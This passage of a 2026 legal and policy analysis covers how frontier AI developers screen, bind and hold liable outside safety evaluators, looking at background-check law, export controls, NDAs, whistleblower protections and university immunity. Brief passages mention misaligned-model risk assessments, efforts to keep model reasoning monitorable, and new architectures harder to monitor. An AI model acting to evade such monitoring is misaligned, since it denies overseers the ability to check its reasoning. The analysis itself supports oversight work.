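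| California Fair Chance Act | Questions about convictions | Generally none, though San Francisco's ordinance also covers contract work |
| Title VII | Discrimination by national origin | Generally none, unless a court treats the developer as a joint employer |
| Citizenship rule in immigration law | Discrimination in hiring and dismissal | Generally none |
| Civil Rights Act of 1866 | Racial discrimination in contracts | Yes, because it covers contracts of every kind |

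The last row matters because courts interpret race in the 1866 act to include ancestry. A developer that refused every evaluator of Chinese or Arab descent could be liable even if none of them was an employee. Some courts also apply the act to discrimination against non-citizens.

Evaluators still have rights against their own employer, so METR must follow the employment laws that apply to an organisation of its size when it screens a recruit. Anthropic, as the host, has fewer such duties and could probably turn away an evaluator over an old conviction without the individual assessment it would owe a job applicant. US law therefore mostly makes outsiders easier to exclude than employees, which is the opposite of what the premise implies.

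### Nationality and export controls

Discrimination law discourages companies from asking about nationality, but export controls can force them to ask. Under the US Export Administration Regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. This "deemed export" may require a licence. Permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum don't count as foreign persons for this purpose.

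AI makes it harder to know when the rule applies, because a model can produce controlled information on demand. Just Security gives the example of testing a model for dangerous chemical, biological or cyber abilities, which might reveal controlled information to the tester. Outside evaluators often run such tests, so the rule could affect them more than most of a developer's employees.

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The order covered foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

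A second letter, on June 26, relaxed the rule for Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that it exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, along with certain trusted partners and their foreign employees. According to the letter as quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, an annex named those partners. For the next four days, a foreign evaluator whose organisation was not in the annex needed a licence that a foreign engineer at Anthropic did not. This is the clearest case of the government treating outsiders as a greater risk than employees, although the government sorted people by employer and did not compare how well they had been vetted.

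On June 30 the department withdrew the controls altogether. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirming that this included deemed exports. DW reports that in his letter, Lutnick linked the decision to Anthropic's promises to detect and address security risks and to cooperate with the government.

The legal basis for the June order was weak or at least untested. Mayer Brown points out that the Commerce Department had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology, and that its published advice had long said remote access to software is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. But the department could send a similar letter about another model, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos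 5* advises companies to consider whether they need controls that assess users' nationality.

In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule introduced a licence requirement for exporting the weights of the most advanced AI models, according to GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Faegre Drinker (2025) specifies that it applied to closed-weight models, whose weights the developer does not publish, trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's new regulation, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), confirms that nobody ever enforced it. The new regulation took effect on November 19, 2026, and formally removed the export category for weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).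 As of early December 2026, US export rules have no category specifically for model weights, but controlled technical information still needs a licence, whether or not it comes from a model.

None of this entitles a developer to admit only citizens. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims that its export-compliance checks discriminated against non-citizens. Nationality would also not be a very useful filter, because the field depends heavily on foreign talent. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad.

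Just Security proposes looking at a person's ties and behaviour instead. US defence export rules offer a model, since in some cases they let companies screen staff for regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with those countries' agents, or business ties there. Under this proposal, most employees would need only a check of immigration status and sanctions lists. People who query unreleased models or run weapons-related tests would get a closer review of foreign contacts, and the few who could move raw weights would get the closest. The same scale could apply to outsiders, because it depends on a person's access rather than their employer. A developer might still have to keep some researchers away from weapons-related tests, because the export rules have a policy of denying licences for Chinese nationals.

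### Britain and the EU

Anthropic runs a criminal check only if the role warrants it and local law allows it, and records only whether the person passed or failed, according to its *Applicant and Employee Privacy Notice (UK, EU and CH)* (2025). The notice covers contractors, consultants and agency staff as well as employees.

Unlike US screening law, European data-protection law protects anyone whose personal data a company handles, whether or not the company might employ them. A company needs a legal basis for each kind of data. For convictions, a private company in the EU generally also needs authorisation under EU or national law, so the rules differ between member states. In Britain, most private employers can obtain only a basic certificate, which omits convictions that the law treats as "spent" after a certain time.

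Nationality is also more sensitive in Britain than in the United States. The Equality Act 2010 includes nationality in its definition of race and protects many contract workers as well as employees. It makes an exception for proportionate measures to safeguard national security, but a British office might have trouble relying on that exception if it excluded foreign evaluators simply because of a letter from the US government. EU law forbids employers to treat citizens of other member states worse than citizens of their own country, but the EU's racial equality directive does not cover unequal treatment based on nationality.

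An outsider in London or Paris has much the same protection against an intrusive background check as an employee does. A developer may be unable to screen either one as closely as it would in California.

### What screening can find

Suppose a developer could run any test it liked on anyone who wanted access. Spies are rare, so even a fairly accurate test would mostly flag innocent people. The National Research Council demonstrated this in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, its 2003 report on lie detectors. The report imagines 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a test sensitive enough to catch 8 of the 10. At that setting, the test also wrongly flags about 16 percent of the 9,990 people who are not spies:

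- spies flagged: 8
- innocent people flagged: about 1,600
- chance that a flagged person is a spy: 8 in about 1,600, or roughly 0.5 percent.

Making the test less sensitive reduces false alarms but lets more spies through. In the report's second example, the test flags only 39 innocent people but catches just 2 of the spies. If investigators gave everyone flagged in the first example a second test, equally accurate and completely independent of the first, it would still flag about 250 innocent people along with 6 spies.

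Still, only 2 of the roughly 8,400 people who pass the first test are spies, so someone who passes is about a quarter as likely to be a spy as someone picked at random. A large employer might accept that improvement if being flagged led only to a polite interview. But with the same test and the same share of spies, a six-person team of outsiders would have about a 65 percent chance of having at least one innocent member flagged, and less than a 1 percent chance of containing a spy. A developer that excluded everyone flagged would often lose a good evaluator and very rarely stop a spy.

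These numbers illustrate the problem of rare events and do not measure how well background checks work. Nobody has published how often developers' checks catch a future leaker or wrongly exclude an honest researcher. A criminal record search would probably flag far fewer people than the imaginary lie detector but also catch fewer spies, because a foreign intelligence service has good reason to choose someone with a clean record.

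Many leakers have nothing in their past for a background check to find. Someone who leaks from conscience may never have broken a rule before, and court records can't show what they will do when they read an alarming safety report two years later. A check also can't identify a first-time seller of secrets whose money troubles began after it. Repeating the check might catch someone who is coerced later, but only if the threat leaves evidence that a screening firm can find, and a frightened researcher may be careful to leave none. Checks are no better at finding careless people, as the theft of METR's access key showed.

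A recent criminal case illustrates the difficulty, though the charges remain unproven. In October 2026 US agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, and charged the engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty. Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues (2026), in *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies*, wrote that the engineer had seemed an ideal candidate on paper, having studied at MIT, worked as an engineer at Meta, lived in the United States for more than a decade and obtained a green card. The engineer was also a part-time partner in a fund that invests in Middle Eastern technology. A check on outside interests might have raised questions about this role, but such roles are legal and not unusual in Silicon Valley.

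Nationality screening under the export rules would not have covered the engineer either, because a green-card holder doesn't count as a foreign person. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), the court filing alleges that the engineer used an internal AI tool to look for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. The charging document also includes surveillance footage from the conference room. If the allegations are true, the useful evidence came from monitoring an employee after hiring, through cameras and activity records.

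Background checks are much better at establishing who someone is than at predicting what that person will do. They can expose a false identity, an invented degree, a sanctioned employer or an undisclosed job with a competitor, all of which matter before a developer lets someone into its office. They may also discourage people with something to hide from applying.

### How the four cases compare

A developer has the most freedom to investigate its own employees, because it controls the whole hiring process and can keep monitoring them for years. It also has the most legal duties to them. In California, these include waiting until it has made an offer to ask about convictions, and disclosing what an investigative report will cover.

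For (b), the nonprofit evaluator in the developer's office, the developer can get nearly the same information as it would for an employee if the evaluator and the nonprofit agree. It can verify identity in person, ask for evidence of the nonprofit's checks and refuse anyone who won't disclose their outside interests. It can also monitor the evaluator's laptop from the first day. It lacks the knowledge that managers gain by working with a colleague for years. That knowledge may be more useful than a search of court records, but managers don't have it about new employees either.

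The premise fits (c), the foreign postdoc, best. Criminal records from the postdoc's home country may be incomplete or unavailable, and the developer may not know the referees. A person on a temporary visa counts as a foreign person under the export rules but isn't protected by the federal ban on citizenship discrimination in hiring. The university is part of a state government and has constitutional duties of equal treatment that a private nonprofit doesn't have, so it may refuse to select researchers by nationality for a developer. OpenAI's supplier rules would not necessarily exclude the postdoc, since they restrict where people are located but have no general citizenship requirement. But most of the difficulty comes from the postdoc's foreign history, and the developer would face much of it again if it hired the postdoc.

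The developer has no confidential information to protect from (d), the independent researcher on the public interface, and little reason to run a background check. A customer's identity may still matter for preventing misuse, and the government can suddenly make nationality matter too, as it did with the June order. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, and both lost access.

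## Nondisclosure agreements and their legal limits

Developers ask the outside researchers they admit to sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA). An evaluator's NDA can use almost the same wording as an employee's, although the case for keeping outsiders at a distance assumes that it binds them less tightly. Evaluators and employees differ more in what the developer can do if they break the agreement, and in which disclosures the law protects regardless of what they signed.

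### What an NDA contains

Developers rarely publish their agreements with evaluators, but most commercial NDAs deal with the same few questions.

A nondisclosure agreement usually begins by defining confidential information. A narrow definition covers only material the developer has marked as confidential, while a broad one covers anything non-public the researcher learns, including in casual conversation with an engineer. Both usually exclude information that is already public, that the researcher knew beforehand or worked out independently, or that someone else was free to pass on. An evaluator who discovers a flaw in a public model can therefore normally publish it, but if the evaluator has also studied an unreleased model, it may be hard to prove where the idea came from.

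An NDA also limits how the researcher can use the information. Someone who receives training logs to assess a model's risks cannot use them to advise another developer, even without disclosing their contents. Some technology companies accept a "residuals" clause, which lets people use whatever they remember. Such a clause would suit an evaluator who works with several developers, but a developer worried about protecting its training methods has good reason to refuse it.

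Duties of confidentiality often last two to five years for ordinary business information and indefinitely for trade secrets. The right period for AI information varies a lot with what is being protected. A release date no longer needs protection once the release happens, while a training method might give a developer an advantage for a year or more.

When the work ends, the researcher must normally return or destroy the material. This is awkward for evaluators, who may need their records to defend a published finding.

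### Why a court can rarely repair a leak

A developer that learns of a breach can ask for an injunction, a court order that might forbid further disclosure or require the researcher to hand over copies. In an emergency, the court can act within days. The developer normally has to show that money could not repair the harm. In many NDAs the recipient concedes this in advance, but US courts don't have to accept the concession.

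An injunction works best when the developer learns of a planned leak in advance, or when the only copy is still on one person's laptop. It is of little use once the information has spread. In January 2000 the DVD industry's licensing body won an injunction against people who had posted a program for breaking DVD copy protection. A California appeals court overturned it in 2004, partly because the program had already spread so widely that the information was probably no longer secret. A researcher's NDA also doesn't bind a newspaper that never signed it.

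The developer can sue for damages instead, but it must prove that the leak caused a loss and estimate the amount with reasonable certainty. Suppose an evaluator describes a training method to a friend at a rival company, whose next model turns out to be much cheaper to train. The developer would have to show that the rival used the tip, that the rival's engineers would not soon have found the method themselves, and how many customers it lost as a result. Most of the evidence would be in the rival's files. Even if the developer won, few researchers could pay a judgment close to the secret's value, and their university or nonprofit might not have to pay.

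The parties can avoid a dispute over the amount of damages by agreeing in advance on a sum owed for a breach. California courts generally enforce such a clause in a business contract if the sum was reasonable at the time of signing, but not if it is a penalty. A suitable sum is hard to choose because one large enough to reflect the value of a training method would look absurd if the evaluator had only mentioned a release date. None of the published summaries of the 2026 evaluation agreements mentions an agreed sum.

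Most of these difficulties would also arise if the leaker were an employee. The developer's advantage over employees comes mainly from what it can do without going to court.

### Leverage over employees and outsiders

A California employer can usually dismiss an employee without first proving a breach of contract. It can't withhold wages already earned, but dismissal normally ends vesting, the process by which employees gain full rights to their shares over several years.

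Equity at AI companies can be worth more than the salary. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali et al., 2026) cites self-reported figures that put an Anthropic engineer's median pay at about $557,000 a year, 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. Employees can sell their shares only at certain times, so they may have several years' salary tied up in the company. Gitau and colleagues also point out that many employees depend on the developer for a work visa and could lose the right to stay in the country if they lose their job.

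A developer has none of this leverage over METR's staff, who receive no salary or shares from it. It can end their access and complain to their employer, which may dismiss them. The developer is even less able to pressure the foreign postdoc in case (c), because the university pays the postdoc's salary and sponsors the visa. If the postdoc lost access, they might lose a publication.

Access matters far more to an evaluation organisation than to a postdoc. METR needs it for much of its work, and if one developer excluded METR for leaking, others would probably hesitate to let it in. METR therefore has a strong reason to discipline staff who leak, which gives the developer some indirect leverage over individual evaluators.

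A developer also has less leverage over employees once they leave. A former engineer who has sold their shares has little to fear from the developer except a lawsuit, and probably knows much more than an evaluator who spent six weeks on site. Comparing evaluators only with current employees therefore overstates how unusual the risk from outsiders is.

### Non-disparagement and non-compete terms

A non-disparagement clause prohibits criticism, even criticism based entirely on public facts. It does not protect information as an NDA does, so it does not keep a training method from a rival.

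In 2024, OpenAI's exit terms became the best-known example of an AI company restricting what former employees could say. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, a departing researcher, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Kokotajlo's refusal also suggests that financial leverage may not stop a person who acts from conscience.

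A non-disparagement clause would make little sense for an evaluator, whose job includes reporting what is wrong. Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI instead protect unfavourable findings.

Non-compete clauses prevent a person from working for a rival for some time after leaving. They can protect secrets that an NDA can't, because a former engineer may use an old employer's methods at a new job without consciously disclosing anything. But California has long treated nearly all of them as void, and since 2024 a state law has extended this to clauses signed elsewhere. An engineer there can leave one frontier developer and immediately join another, with only an NDA and trade-secret law to protect the first developer's secrets.

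The California statute isn't limited to employees. It could conflict with the cool-off periods in OpenAI's protocols for evaluators if OpenAI used them to bar individuals from changing jobs. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that judges should assess restrictions between businesses by whether they are reasonable. Judges would probably apply this more lenient test to OpenAI's rule that a supplier's staff may not do similar work for another AI lab at the same time, at least as a contract between two companies.

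An NDA can also be so broad that it works as a non-compete. In 2020 a California appeals court refused to enforce a trading firm's confidentiality terms because they covered almost anything a former employee might use in the securities business. A developer that defined "everything learned about AI safety" as confidential would risk a similar ruling.

### What an NDA cannot silence

Courts generally won't enforce a contract that hides a crime from the authorities, and an NDA doesn't excuse anyone from answering a valid subpoena. Some statutes also prevent the developer from suing the person who reports, and others prohibit retaliation such as dismissal. Outside researchers need both kinds of protection, but retaliation against them would usually mean ending their access.

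The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 added a trade-secret immunity to the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. A person is not liable under federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers disclosure in a court filing made under seal. Winston & Strawn's *Immunity Granted for First Time Under Defend Trade Secrets Act* describes a 2018 case in which the court held that the immunity covered a dismissed manager who had given company documents to a lawyer during a discrimination suit.

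The immunity protects any individual, so it covers a METR evaluator or a visiting postdoc as well as employees. Employers must mention it in confidentiality agreements with employees, contractors and consultants. An employer that doesn't cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from the person it failed to tell. It is unclear whether an unpaid evaluator from a nonprofit counts as a contractor under this rule.

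The immunity applies to claims under trade-secret law but doesn't expressly cover claims for breach of contract, so a developer might still try to sue under the NDA. It also requires a suspected violation of law, and many dangerous things an AI company might do are legal.

A US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule states that "No person may take any action to impede an individual" from contacting its staff about possible violations of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement (eCFR, *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*). When the SEC sued Collector's Coffee, an online auction platform for sports memorabilia, the court held that the rule protects investors as well as employees, according to the National Law Review. The same reasoning should cover an evaluator. Armstrong Teasdale's *SEC Extends Whistleblower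 Protection Rules to Private Business Use of Employee Confidentiality Agreements* reports that the SEC has also applied the rule to a private company.

In July 2024, anonymous whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI under this rule. According to Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs*, they alleged that OpenAI's agreements required employees to get consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities and to give up any whistleblower award. Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Sam Altman about the agreements that August. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) now lets people report concerns to an outside authority without telling the company first. The policy applies to employees and to "anyone else providing services to OpenAI", which might include some evaluators.

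The rule's main limit is that an evaluator could use it to report that a developer had lied to investors about a model's safety, but not simply that the model was unsafe.

Under California's SB 53, a 2025 AI safety law, a frontier developer may not enforce a contract that prevents a "covered employee" from reporting a catastrophic risk to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees are protected only when they report a violation of law.

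A risk counts as catastrophic only if it involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Retaliation carries a fine of up to $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a large developer, though the employee can also sue.

SB 53 does not protect contractors and outside evaluators from retaliation. The San Francisco Public Press reports that late changes to the bill narrowed its whistleblower provisions and removed a reference to third-party audits, and early drafts appear to have covered contractors.

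SB 53 may still help outsiders indirectly. It prohibits large frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks. An evaluator who suspects such a violation could presumably report it to the attorney general in confidence and rely on the federal trade-secret immunity. The developer could still end the evaluator's access in response.

The EU appendix to OpenAI's policy lists contractors, subcontractors, suppliers, volunteers and former employees among the people protected by the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive. An evaluator who learned of a breach through their work would probably qualify, even if the developer didn't pay them. The directive can also excuse someone from an NDA if they had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach.

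The EU's Whistleblower Directive also protects some disclosures to the press or the public, unlike the American protections described here. The person must normally have reported the matter to an authority first and seen no appropriate action, or have reason to believe that the danger is imminent or that the authority would fail them. The report must concern a breach of EU law, which now includes the AI Act.

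In May 2025 Grassley and five other senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). It would protect people who report violations of federal law, security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to the public. No contract could waive these rights. The bill went to a Senate committee, and Legisletter's *S. 1792* lists no later action. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The draft Great American AI Act, which covers AI more broadly, has its own whistleblower provisions. None of these proposals had become law when Sayidali and colleagues wrote about them in August 2026.

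The bill covers employees and independent contractors, but it defines an employer as someone who pays them for their work. METR and Transluce take no such payment from the developer, so their staff would have no protection against it. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. They would also prohibit NDAs that discourage protected reports, because a person who believes an unenforceable clause is binding may stay silent.

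| Protection | What a person can report | Does it cover an outside evaluator? |
|---|---|---|
| Defend Trade Secrets Act | Suspected violations of law, in confidence, to officials or a lawyer | Yes, against trade-secret claims |
| SEC rule | Possible securities violations, to SEC staff | Probably |
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic risks and violations, to authorities or inside the company | No |
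| EU directive | Breaches of EU law, sometimes publicly | Probably, if they learned of the breach through work |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Violations of federal law, security lapses, and failures to respond to serious dangers | Not if the developer doesn't pay them |

Outsiders therefore have some protection against being sued, but in the United States they have very little against losing access. This gives a developer more control over an honest evaluator than the argument for distance suggests.

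### The OpenAI firings

None of these laws clearly covers an employee who tells an outside evaluator too much. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, cites press reports that the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, and that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

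OpenAI fired three safety researchers over what it called a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The company gave no further details.

The researchers answered in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, describe three quite different situations:

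- Korbak was the technical contact for METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. The letter maintains that Korbak tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing at the time. Korbak said separately that the reason given for the dismissal was the way Korbak had communicated with METR.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable enough to monitor. The letter describes this work as coordinated with executives and board members, and says Balesni removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
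- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove the access when it was no longer necessary. IT failed to do so. Wang then opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes.

All three denied being the source of a press leak about new model architectures that would be harder to monitor. Koch (2026) reports in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that Balesni also said OpenAI had complained of too much talking to outside safety organisations.

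The two accounts may be more compatible than they seem, because a person can break a rule in good faith, believing that a conversation is part of the job. Much depends on what METR was entitled to know. If Korbak gave METR information it needed for an investigation OpenAI had invited it to conduct, this was hardly a leak, but going well beyond that scope would have been a breach even with a good motive. OpenAI hasn't published enough to settle the question.

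Congressman Greg Casar thought it looked as if OpenAI was firing whistleblowers. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Nolan quotes, was more cautious, saying that California law protects disclosures to the government or within the company, but not to private groups or the press. He thought disclosures to private groups probably shouldn't be protected, though that didn't make the firings right.

Korbak and colleagues were most worried about the employees who remained. They wrote that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly and to work with outside experts in ways that had previously been normal. They asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The fear is plausible, since an employee who sees METR's contact person dismissed has an obvious reason to say less to METR. But the claim comes from one side of the dispute, and nobody has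 published evidence of how many employees changed their behaviour.

The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as a reason to stop working with METR. OpenAI instead included METR in its November programme. Apollo's rules for talking to employees under that programme are clearer than rules a company writes during an investigation, but they are much more restrictive than the open contact the researchers wanted.

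The case supports the view that developers can punish employees more easily than outsiders. OpenAI could dismiss Korbak without a lawsuit, while METR kept its relationship with the company. But a developer that can dismiss people quickly, without explaining exactly what they did, may frighten the employees whom evaluators most need to hear from.

### Broad secrecy terms

Developers have a serious argument for broad NDAs. They can't always tell in advance which details will help a rival, and a competitor may be able to combine several that look harmless. Sometimes a safety finding is also a trade secret. If a company is building a model whose reasoning people can't read, for example, the public has good reason to want to know, but so do competitors interested in the design.

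Letting employees decide which outsiders should hear a secret also has drawbacks. A law that protected disclosures to any "safety organisation" would have to define the term, and some organisations that met the definition would have poor security. Even METR, a careful organisation, lost an access key to an attacker.

The opposing argument is that secrecy makes the evaluators' own work worse, regardless of what the public learns. A METR staff member who worked on the spring pilot described this on the blog Planned Obsolescence. METR had to justify each question by its connection to the risk of misaligned models, so it couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months only a small group within METR could discuss all the evidence, and one employee spent three weeks hiding from their own manager any hint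 of how an exercise was going. When the group could talk to more of its peers, they raised many considerations it had missed.

The same writer concedes that complete openness would destroy extremely valuable intellectual property and give up much of the US lead over China. In practice, then, the disagreement is about how much an NDA should cover.

Broadening an NDA probably adds less security than it seems to. Even a narrow but sensibly drafted NDA would cover weights, architecture and training methods, which are what a spy or someone selling secrets would want, and such a person would break a broad agreement as readily as a narrow one. The extra breadth mainly restricts honest people who want to discuss facts of doubtful commercial value, such as a weak monitoring system or a test that the company skipped. It also spares the developer some arguments over borderline details, and may make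 a nervous legal department more willing to share anything at all.

A developer could get most of that benefit from a broad duty of confidentiality with clear exceptions for reports to government and for an evaluator's overall conclusions. Anthropic's October terms for METR move toward this by limiting removals from published findings to predefined categories. The exception for government is easier to justify than one for the press or private groups, because officials can investigate a danger without revealing the secret to competitors.

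## When the researcher's institution must answer for a leak

Outside researchers usually work for a university or nonprofit. If one of them leaks a frontier developer's training method, institutional liability, the institution's legal duty to answer for its researcher's breach, could let the developer sue the institution as well as the researcher. The developer has no second defendant when its own engineer leaks, because it is the engineer's employer. Collecting damages from an institution is difficult, however, because many universities have legal protection or refuse terms that would make them liable, and small nonprofits have little money.

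### How an institution becomes liable

The most direct way to make an institution answer for a leak is to have it sign the access agreement and accept responsibility in it for its staff. The institution then breaks the contract if one of them reveals information the agreement protects. But a signature binds only the party that gives it. When the sensor company MedSense sued two University of Maryland professors for publishing its alleged trade secrets, the judge in *MedSense, LLC v. Univ. Sys* (2020) found no facts showing that the professors, as opposed to the university, had a duty to keep the information secret. A developer that wants to hold both responsible should have the institution sign the access agreement and the researcher sign an NDA.

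An employer that signed nothing can also be liable, because the law generally holds employers responsible for wrongs their staff commit while doing their jobs. The MedSense judge asked whether the professors had acted for personal reasons or to further the university's business, and counted conduct with both motives as part of the job. The judge was deciding whether the professors had immunity, but courts use much the same test to decide whether an employer must pay. An evaluator who accidentally leaves a confidential figure in a chart is doing their job, but one who sells a training method to a rival probably isn't, so the employer may owe nothing for some of the most harmful leaks.

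The third route is an indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's loss. According to the University of Illinois' *Contractual Liability & Indemnity*, indemnities apply when someone outside the contract suffers harm. If an evaluator leaked customer data and the customers sued the developer, the evaluator's institution would pay. A leaked training method mainly harms the developer itself, and an ordinary indemnity may not cover that loss unless the parties add it to the contract.

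### State universities

Many state universities can't give an open-ended indemnity. Auburn University's *Memorandum on Governing Law Jurisdiciton and Venue* (2023) tells contract partners that the university may not agree to indemnify anyone. Alabama's attorney general considers almost any such promise a violation of Auburn's immunity under the state constitution.

The Texas constitution forbids the state to give public money to private parties without express authority. The University of Texas will promise to cover a sponsor's losses from its negligence, but only "to the extent authorized under the Constitution and laws of the State of Texas", according to the University of Texas System's *Review of Indemnification Clauses*. The system's *Explanation of Indemnification Limitations and Insurance* lists the only harms for which Texas accepts negligence claims, which are injury, death and property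 damage, the last up to $100,000 per incident. The harm must also involve a vehicle, motorised equipment or physical property, so a leaked training method would almost certainly not qualify. The state's policy is also generally not to buy liability insurance for its employees' wrongs.

Other states are less strict. Iowa State University's lawyers recommend a substitute clause in which each side covers losses from its own negligence, as far as state law permits (*Alternate Indemnification Clauses*). The *2023 Hawaii Revised Statutes* (2023) let the state's university indemnify a research sponsor that requires it, if the university's lawyers review the promise favourably and the university has bought enough insurance. Policies can also differ within a state. The contracts office at the University of Colorado Boulder tells sponsors that the university "cannot cover a sponsor's loss", while the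 Colorado State University System's *Policy and Procedures Manual* allows indemnities for certain contractors after specific approval.

A developer without an indemnity could still try to sue for damages. But the Eleventh Amendment to the US Constitution generally bars private parties from suing a state for damages in federal court without the state's consent, and courts usually extend this immunity to state universities.

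MedSense licensed sensor technology from the University of Maryland and hired the two professors who invented it to develop it further. The company alleged that they then published five articles revealing its secrets. One of its contracts required the university to send it any paper 30 days before submission, so that the company could check for confidential information. In *Medsense, LLC v. University System of Maryland et al* (2019), the federal court in Maryland dismissed the suit. It held that Congress had not removed the states' immunity when it passed the Defend Trade Secrets Act. Only MedSense had agreed in the licence to accept the federal court's authority.

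The judge also found the professors immune, because Maryland protects state employees from personal liability for acts within their jobs unless they acted with malice or gross negligence, and MedSense's allegations showed neither. A developer in MedSense's position could therefore find that the researcher is immune because publishing was part of the job, and that the university is immune because it belongs to the state.

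MedSense still had one possible route. Maryland lets people sue it in its own courts over written contracts signed by an authorised official. A developer that admits a Maryland researcher should therefore expect to litigate in those courts and get the university's signature, since a professor's emailed assurance would not be enough.

Federal courts can sometimes order state officials to stop breaking federal law. In *KaZee, Inc. v. Callender* (2020), a federal court in Texas allowed a software company to seek such an order against two officials of a state medical school. The company claimed that the school was using its medical-records program at sites its licence didn't cover. It had earlier demanded $20 million in fees, but after its first suit met an immunity defence, it filed a second asking only for an order to stop the use. Such an order can help a developer when a university keeps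 using its secret, but does little once the secret is public.

Georgia law is more favorable to plaintiffs. The University of Georgia asked a branding agency to present its ideas, assured it that the information would stay confidential, and then gave recordings of the presentations to the competitor that won the contract. In *One Sixty Over Ninety, LLC v. Board of Regents* (2019), Georgia's Court of Appeals let the agency sue for misappropriation of trade secrets under the state's Tort Claims Act, but did not decide whether the material was secret. The act limits one claimant to $1 million per occurrence, so even a developer that won would recover little of a large loss. Orrick's *Are State Governments Immune From Suit For Misappropriation Of Trade Secrets?* (2019) notes that each state is likely to handle immunity from these suits differently.

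In March 2026 the US Supreme Court may have weakened some universities' protection. It ruled unanimously that New Jersey's public transport company was not an arm of the state and so could not share the state's immunity from suits in other states' courts (SCOTUSblog, *Galette v. New Jersey Transit Corporation* (2026)). The Court relied heavily on the company's status as a separate corporation responsible for its own debts. Later that month, a federal judge in New York relied on the ruling to reject the same company's Eleventh Amendment defence in a case that included trade-secret claims, according to the law firm Patterson Belknap.

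Some state universities are also separate corporations, so a developer could try the same argument against them. It might well fail against Maryland's university system, which state statutes define as an instrumentality of the state. The National Law Review notes that the ruling does not change the states' own immunity laws.

### Why universities refuse secrecy terms

Research universities often reject the terms a developer cares about most, so the developer can't hold them to those terms after a leak. They commonly cite NSDD-189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, a directive President Reagan issued in September 1985. It covers federally funded "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a 2010 Defense Department memo concluded that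 if national security requires control over such research, "classification is the only appropriate mechanism".

The directive applies to federally funded work, and its definition of fundamental research excludes proprietary research, so it doesn't prohibit a university from protecting a company's secrets. A more practical worry for universities is losing the licensing exemption that US export rules give to the results of fundamental research. Without it, a university might need a licence before some of its foreign researchers could work on a project.

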